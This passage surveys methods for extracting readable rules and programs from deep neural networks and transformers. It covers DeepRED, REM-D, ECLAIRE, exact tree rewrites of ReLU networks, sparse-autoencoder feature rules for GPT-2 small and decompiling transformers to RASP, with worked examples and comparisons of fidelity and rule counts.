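Zilke and colleagues tried DeepRED on five networks with two to five hidden layers. Of 141 runs with different settings, 65 exceeded the limits of 10 gigabytes of memory or 24 hours. One network, which separated handwritten 1s from other digits, had 784 inputs but only 15 hidden units. DeepRED finished 4 of 21 runs on this network, and only after a preliminary step had removed the less important inputs.

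DeepRED's best result came from a network that the researchers built by hand to compute whether an odd number of its eight binary inputs are true. They compared DeepRED with a simple pedagogical method that trained C4.5 on the network's outputs for the training examples. With 150 of the 256 possible inputs used for training, C4.5 did no better than guessing on the rest, while DeepRED's best rules classified them all correctly.

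A smaller version with four inputs shows why access to the hidden layers helped. Suppose the network first checks whether each pair of inputs contains an odd number of 1s, then combines the two results. In the best case, according to Zilke and colleagues, DeepRED needs only these four examples out of 16:

| x1, x2 | x3, x4 | First pair odd? | Second pair odd? | Whole input odd? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
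| 0, 0 | 1, 1 | No | No | No |
| 1, 1 | 0, 1 | No | Yes | Yes |
| 1, 0 | 0, 0 | Yes | No | Yes |
| 0, 1 | 1, 0 | Yes | Yes | No |

The examples contain every combination that each step can receive, although they omit most combinations of the four inputs.

People designed this network's structure to match the task, and a trained network's structure may not match its task as closely. The comparison also left out the main advantage of pedagogical methods, which is that they can query the network. A method that could do so would have queried it on all 256 inputs.

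DeepRED's final rules for the eight-input network were no easier to read than a list of the correct inputs. There were 128 rules with eight conditions each, or 1,024 conditions in total. Fourteen rules with two conditions each would be enough if they could refer to intermediate terms such as "this pair is odd", but DeepRED's substitution step removes those terms.

Of two artificial tasks with five attributes, DeepRED did better on the one that involved comparing attributes with each other, and the pedagogical method did much better on the one that suited a decision tree.

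### Why the rules multiply

Substituting each layer's rules into those of the layer above can produce enormous rule sets. Suppose a network has three hidden layers, and one rule for a class has two conditions on the third. If each condition, at every layer, can be met in three ways, each with two conditions on the layer below, substitution turns that one rule into 3^14, or about 4.8 million, rules on the inputs before any simplification.

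| Rules written in terms of | Number of rules | Conditions per rule |
|---|---|---|
| Third hidden layer | 1 | 2 |
| Second hidden layer | 9 | 4 |
| First hidden layer | 729 | 8 |
| Inputs | 4,782,969 | 16 |

In practice, many of these combinations are contradictory or redundant, so the final set can be much smaller.

*REM* (Shams, Dimanov and colleagues, 2021) makes this procedure more efficient. Its method, REM-D, uses C5.0, a faster successor to C4.5 that produces smaller rule sets. REM-D also substitutes each layer's rules as soon as it has them and removes contradictions before moving down a layer, so it learns trees only for conditions that are still needed. In the worst case, the computation still grows exponentially with the number of layers and the length of the rules.

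REM-D was tested on networks that classified breast tumours from the activity of about 1,000 genes. The networks had two hidden layers, of 128 and 16 units. For telling ductal from lobular tumours, the median rule set had 137 rules, took less than three minutes to extract and had an average fidelity of 88.4%. The rules were 88.6% accurate, which is worse than always answering "ductal", since 91.3% of the tumours were ductal.

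Most of the lobular rules that included the gene CDH1 required its activity to be low, and all the ductal rules that included it required its activity to be high. This agrees with earlier research on lobular tumours. The researchers had added CDH1 and three other genes to the inputs because earlier work had linked them to the difference between lobular and ductal tumours, so the result is a useful check on the rules but not a discovery.

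### ECLAIRE

Shams also worked on ECLAIRE, which Espinosa Zarlenga, Shams and Jamnik (2021) described in *Efficient Decompositional Rule Extraction for Deep Neural Networks*. It avoids the multiplication by replacing a whole rule at once:

1. For each hidden layer separately, learn rules that predict the network's answer from that layer's activations.
2. For each of these rules, mark the training examples that satisfy all its conditions.
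3. Learn new rules that predict the marks directly from the inputs.
4. Combine the new rules from every layer into one set, and let them vote on each case.

If two conditions can each be met in three ways, DeepRED must consider nine combinations. ECLAIRE instead learns rules for when both conditions hold together, and three rules might be enough. It learns these rules directly from the network's inputs, skipping the layers in between. With C5.0, its running time grows linearly with the number of hidden layers and at most cubically with the number of examples. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues call ECLAIRE decompositional, although it never writes a separate rule for each unit.

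They compared it with REM-D, with a version of DeepRED that uses C5.0, and with a pedagogical method that applies C5.0 to the network's answers on the training examples. The networks had two to five hidden layers and at most 248 hidden units. Each cell gives the average fidelity, number of rules and running time:

| Task | Pedagogical C5.0 | DeepRED | REM-D | ECLAIRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusive-or | 53.0%, 1 rule, 0.2 s | 88.1%, 9,150 rules, 391 s | 88.2%, 3,337 rules, 116 s | 91.4%, 87 rules, 4 s |
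| Breast cancer, hormone-receptor status | 93.0%, 22 rules, 21 s | 92.3%, 4,141 rules, 329 s | 92.3%, 1,573 rules, 155 s | 94.7%, 48 rules, 61 s |
| Breast cancer, ductal or lobular | 89.3%, 13 rules, 17 s | 89.3%, 599 rules, 523 s | 89.4%, 71 rules, 128 s | 89.4%, 30 rules, 54 s |
| MAGIC, particle physics | 85.4%, 58 rules, 3 s | 81.0%, 5,143 rules, 708 s | 81.1%, 3,617 rules, 356 s | 87.4%, 396 rules, 58 s |
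| MiniBooNE, particle physics | 94.1%, 151 rules, 87 s | 86.4%, 263 rules, 3,983 s | 87.3%, 1,183 rules, 2,981 s | 94.6%, 1,485 rules, 2,931 s |
| Recognising 26 letters | 60.3%, 468 rules, 5 s | 4.1%, 16,203 rules, 2,849 s | 4.0%, 13,144 rules, 1,577 s | 55.7%, 1,219 rules, 473 s |

ECLAIRE was clearly better than the two earlier decompositional methods, DeepRED and REM-D. Many of their runs on the physics data took more than six hours, so the researchers had to use settings that produced much cruder trees.

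ECLAIRE compares much less favourably with the pedagogical method. On MiniBooNE, it gained half a percentage point of fidelity but needed ten times as many rules and took 34 times as long. On letters, it did worse. A variant that also learned rules directly from the inputs reached 64.7%, still a poor match for a network that was 95% accurate.

ECLAIRE had a large advantage only on the exclusive-or task, which has ten features between 0 and 1. The class depends on whether exactly one of the first two is above 0.5. Neither feature is informative alone, so C5.0 found no useful test and gave every case the same answer. The study didn't include TREPAN, which can generate more cases and use an M-of-N test to check whether both features are above 0.5. That test has an information gain of 0.31. But TREPAN's search begins with the best single condition, so it might start with the wrong feature.

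Even ECLAIRE's 87 rules, with a fidelity of 91.4%, were far from the best description of the network. Two rules with two conditions each describe exclusive-or exactly, and because the network was right on 96.6% of test cases, their fidelity would have been 96.6%. ECLAIRE's rules did concentrate on the two relevant features, whereas many of the rules from DeepRED and REM-D relied on irrelevant ones.

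The number of rules also varied greatly between training sessions for the older methods. On exclusive-or, REM-D averaged 3,337 rules with a standard deviation of 6,281, while ECLAIRE averaged 87 with a standard deviation of 16. Shams and colleagues had suggested that some trained networks are more interpretable than others. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues argued that the substitution step causes the variation, because it multiplies small differences between trees. ECLAIRE's steadier results support this explanation.

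### Rewriting a ReLU network exactly

Many deep networks use ReLU units, which output either their net input or zero. A tree can reproduce such a network exactly. Take a network with two inputs and two hidden units:

h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2)

h2 = ReLU(x2 − x1)

y = h1 + h2

Each hidden unit is either on or off, which gives four cases:

| h1 | h2 | When this happens | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| On | On | Never, since x1 can't be both larger and smaller than x2 | None |
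| On | Off | x1 is larger than x2 | x1 − x2 |
| Off | On | x2 is larger than x1 | x2 − x1 |
| Off | Off | x1 equals x2 | 0 |

Within each case, the output is a weighted sum of the inputs. This also holds for larger networks. Once we know which units in one layer are on, each net input in the next layer is a weighted sum of the original inputs, so a tree can test the units one after another.

*Towards Interpretable ANNs* uses this idea in an algorithm called EC-DT. On 20 problems, its trees had 100% fidelity. The networks had two hidden layers of five units each, so the units had up to 1,024 combinations of on and off. After the algorithm removed contradictory rules and pruned the trees, the average number left ranged from about 10 to 282, depending on the problem.

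Each rule had 9 to 11 conditions, roughly one for every hidden unit, and a network with 1,000 hidden units would need about 1,000 per rule. (Verifiers use bounds to avoid working through most of these combinations, but they don't have to produce a readable description.)

Even 11 conditions can be too many to understand. One EC-DT rule identifies human skin from the red, green and blue values of a point in a photograph. Its first condition is

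−0.47 × blue + 1.51 × green + 0.04 × red > −5.23

and the other ten look similar. In fact, no colour can satisfy all 11 conditions as the paper prints them. If one multiplies the fourth, sixth, eighth and last by suitable positive numbers and adds them up, the colours cancel and leave the false statement that 47 is greater than 52. The probable cause is that the printed weights are rounded to two decimal places. A reader would have to solve a linear program to notice.

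Exactness can also make the rules much more complex for very little gain in fidelity. On a task of detecting whether a room is occupied, C5 trees fitted to the network's answers reached 99.95% fidelity with an average of 2.5 rules, most with a single condition. The exact trees needed an average of 13.5 rules with 11 conditions each to match the remaining 0.05%.

### When the inputs are images or text

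A pedagogical method can question a deep network as easily as a shallow one, because it needs only the answers. For the skin network, one rule from a C5 tree is short enough to check by hand:

- skin if blue is above 92, green is at most 157 and red is above 231

The rule covers about 618,000 of the 16.8 million possible colours, including vivid magentas that are not skin colours, such as red 240, green 0 and blue 255. These colours are probably rare in the photographs of people that supplied the data, so they would barely lower the rule's measured accuracy on similar data. A single query to the network with one of these colours would show whether it makes the same mistake.

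This rule is readable because each input is a colour value. A network that classifies whole photographs receives three such values for every pixel, or 150,528 inputs for VGG16. A condition such as "red is above 200 at row 80, column 112" tests whatever is at that pixel, so if the object moves slightly to the left, the condition may test the background instead. Text has a similar problem because adding a word at the start of a sentence changes the position of every later word. The exact tree has the same problem, and each of its tests could also combine all 150,528 inputs.

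Shams and colleagues acknowledged that rules about individual pixels may not be informative. They suggested using image patches or concepts with a clear meaning instead, such as "lung opacity" in an X-ray. This requires a reliable way to detect the chosen concepts, and the rules can't reveal that the network uses a concept outside that set.

The same limit applies to questioning language models. Ozaki and colleagues' trees for BERT models were readable because every sentence had the same few parts, and the rules referred to those parts. But the trees couldn't show whether rewording a sentence would change the model's answer.

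Generating cases is also harder for images and text. TREPAN draws each feature separately, and drawing the pixels of a photograph this way would produce something close to random noise. Querying the network with real images or texts is safer.

### Rules inside a language model

Most language models are now transformers. They process text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and use attention heads to bring information from earlier tokens to the current one. A head scores how relevant each earlier token is, then averages the information at those positions, weighted by the scores.

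A single unit in a deep network may mean little, an objection Craven had raised about ordinary networks. One response is to train a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to express a layer's activations as a combination of a few patterns from a large dictionary. Researchers call these patterns features and hope that each will have a recognisable meaning, such as "Canadian city". They can then write rules about features instead of single units.

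Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, did this for GPT-2 small. They looked for three kinds of rule:

- **Skip-gram rules:** a Canadian city earlier in the text, followed by "speaks", makes "English" more likely.
- **Absence rules:** "Montreal" earlier in the text, followed by "speaks", makes "English" less likely.
- **Counting rules:** the effect depends on how often something appears, such as the word "games".

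The model's weights show how strongly one feature attends to an earlier one, and how much that earlier feature then raises or lowers the head's output. For each output feature, the researchers selected 100 promising earlier features and paired each with 100 features of the current token. They ranked the 10,000 pairs either from the weights alone or by estimating each pair's effect on a small sample of text.

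One test of skip-gram rules covered 100 output features from every attention head. For each feature, it used the 100 passages that activated the feature most strongly and 100 that didn't activate it at all, with half of these held out for evaluation. About 100 rules were enough to describe most features well, though the rules were less accurate in higher layers.

This test is easier than predicting a feature in ordinary text, because it leaves out weak activations and uses equal numbers of active and inactive cases. Suppose a set of rules detects 90% of the active cases but also wrongly flags 10% of the inactive ones. In the balanced test, 90% of its positive predictions are correct, but in ordinary text only about 8% would be correct if the feature is active for 1% of tokens.

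Reading the weights can reveal absence rules. For example, one feature responds to the ends of web addresses, but less if "twitter" appears earlier. Someone who looked only at passages that activate the feature would probably miss this. The researchers confirmed the general effect in the first layer by adding suppressing words to the start of passages, which lowered the features' activations. It is less clear how common such rules are, because the paper's figures range from "over a fourth" of features to a majority.

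The description is still far from complete. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, so 100 rules for each sampled feature would already total about 1.4 million. Each rule also covers only one layer, and the rules leave out the feedforward layers between the attention layers. Friedman and colleagues note that describing later layers in terms of earlier ones produces a growing list of increasingly complex rules, which is the problem DeepRED had.

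### Programs instead of rules

A program can describe some transformers much more briefly than a list of rules can. In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) extracted programs from small transformers they had trained on tasks such as copying a sequence or matching brackets. RASP is a family of programming languages whose instructions correspond to operations in a transformer. In their version, a program can score pairs of positions, average information using those scores, and apply a function at each position.

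The method first rewrites the whole transformer as a program. The rewrite is exact if fixed linear steps can replace the model's normalisation steps, which rescale the activations. All the program's variables start from the tokens and their positions, so hidden units don't need names.

The exact program is too large to read. With H attention heads in the first layer, two initial variables become 2 + 2H + 1, and each later layer multiplies the number again. By the same construction, a model with 12 layers of 12 heads, like GPT-2 small, would need about 49 trillion variables. The method therefore removes parts that have little effect on the output, working in stages and without writing the program out in full. Where possible, it also replaces tables of learned numbers with simple operations such as "find the same token" or "look at the previous position".

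Huang and colleagues accepted a program if it matched the transformer on at least 90% of inputs. An input counted as a match only if the two agreed at every position scored during training. This makes the 90% threshold stricter than it sounds, because a program that agreed with the transformer 99% of the time at each of 20 positions, with independent errors, would match it on only about 82% of inputs.

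One task was to find the most common symbol in a sequence. A program can do this by giving every symbol so far equal weight and choosing the one with the largest share. After "a, b, a", the shares are two-thirds and one-third, so it chooses "a". The same steps work for a sequence of any length, whereas a list of conjunctive rules would need trillions of rules for a sequence of 50 symbols.

The method often found short programs in transformers that could handle sequences longer than those they were trained on, but it did not succeed on transformers that failed on longer sequences. Huang and colleagues suggest that the failing models use more tangled mechanisms. If so, the method works best on models that have learned a simple solution and is least useful for explaining why the others fail. It also applies only to models with an older position encoding that most current language models don't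 use.

### Which of the old obstacles remain?

Computing time matters less than it did in the 1990s. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues ran all their experiments on a 2016 laptop. Using half the training examples roughly halved ECLAIRE's running time and number of rules, and lowered fidelity by at most half a percentage point. Rule extraction also no longer requires the assumption that units are fully on or off. Special training is now optional, although González, Loza Mencía and Fürnkranz still found it useful to retrain a deep network before extracting rules in *Re-Training Deep Neural Networks to Facilitate Boolean Concept Extraction*.

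The number of rules is still a serious problem. *CGXplain* (2023) reports a method that made rule sets more than 80% smaller while improving fidelity. But cutting ECLAIRE's 1,485 rules for MiniBooNE by 80% would leave about 300, roughly as many as Subset produced for DNA in 1993.

Hidden units that lack individual meanings also remain an obstacle. The features found by sparse autoencoders are better candidates for the terms in a rule, but someone has to work out what each one represents. Researchers usually do this by reading the passages that activate the feature most strongly, which can give an incomplete answer, as the "twitter" example shows.
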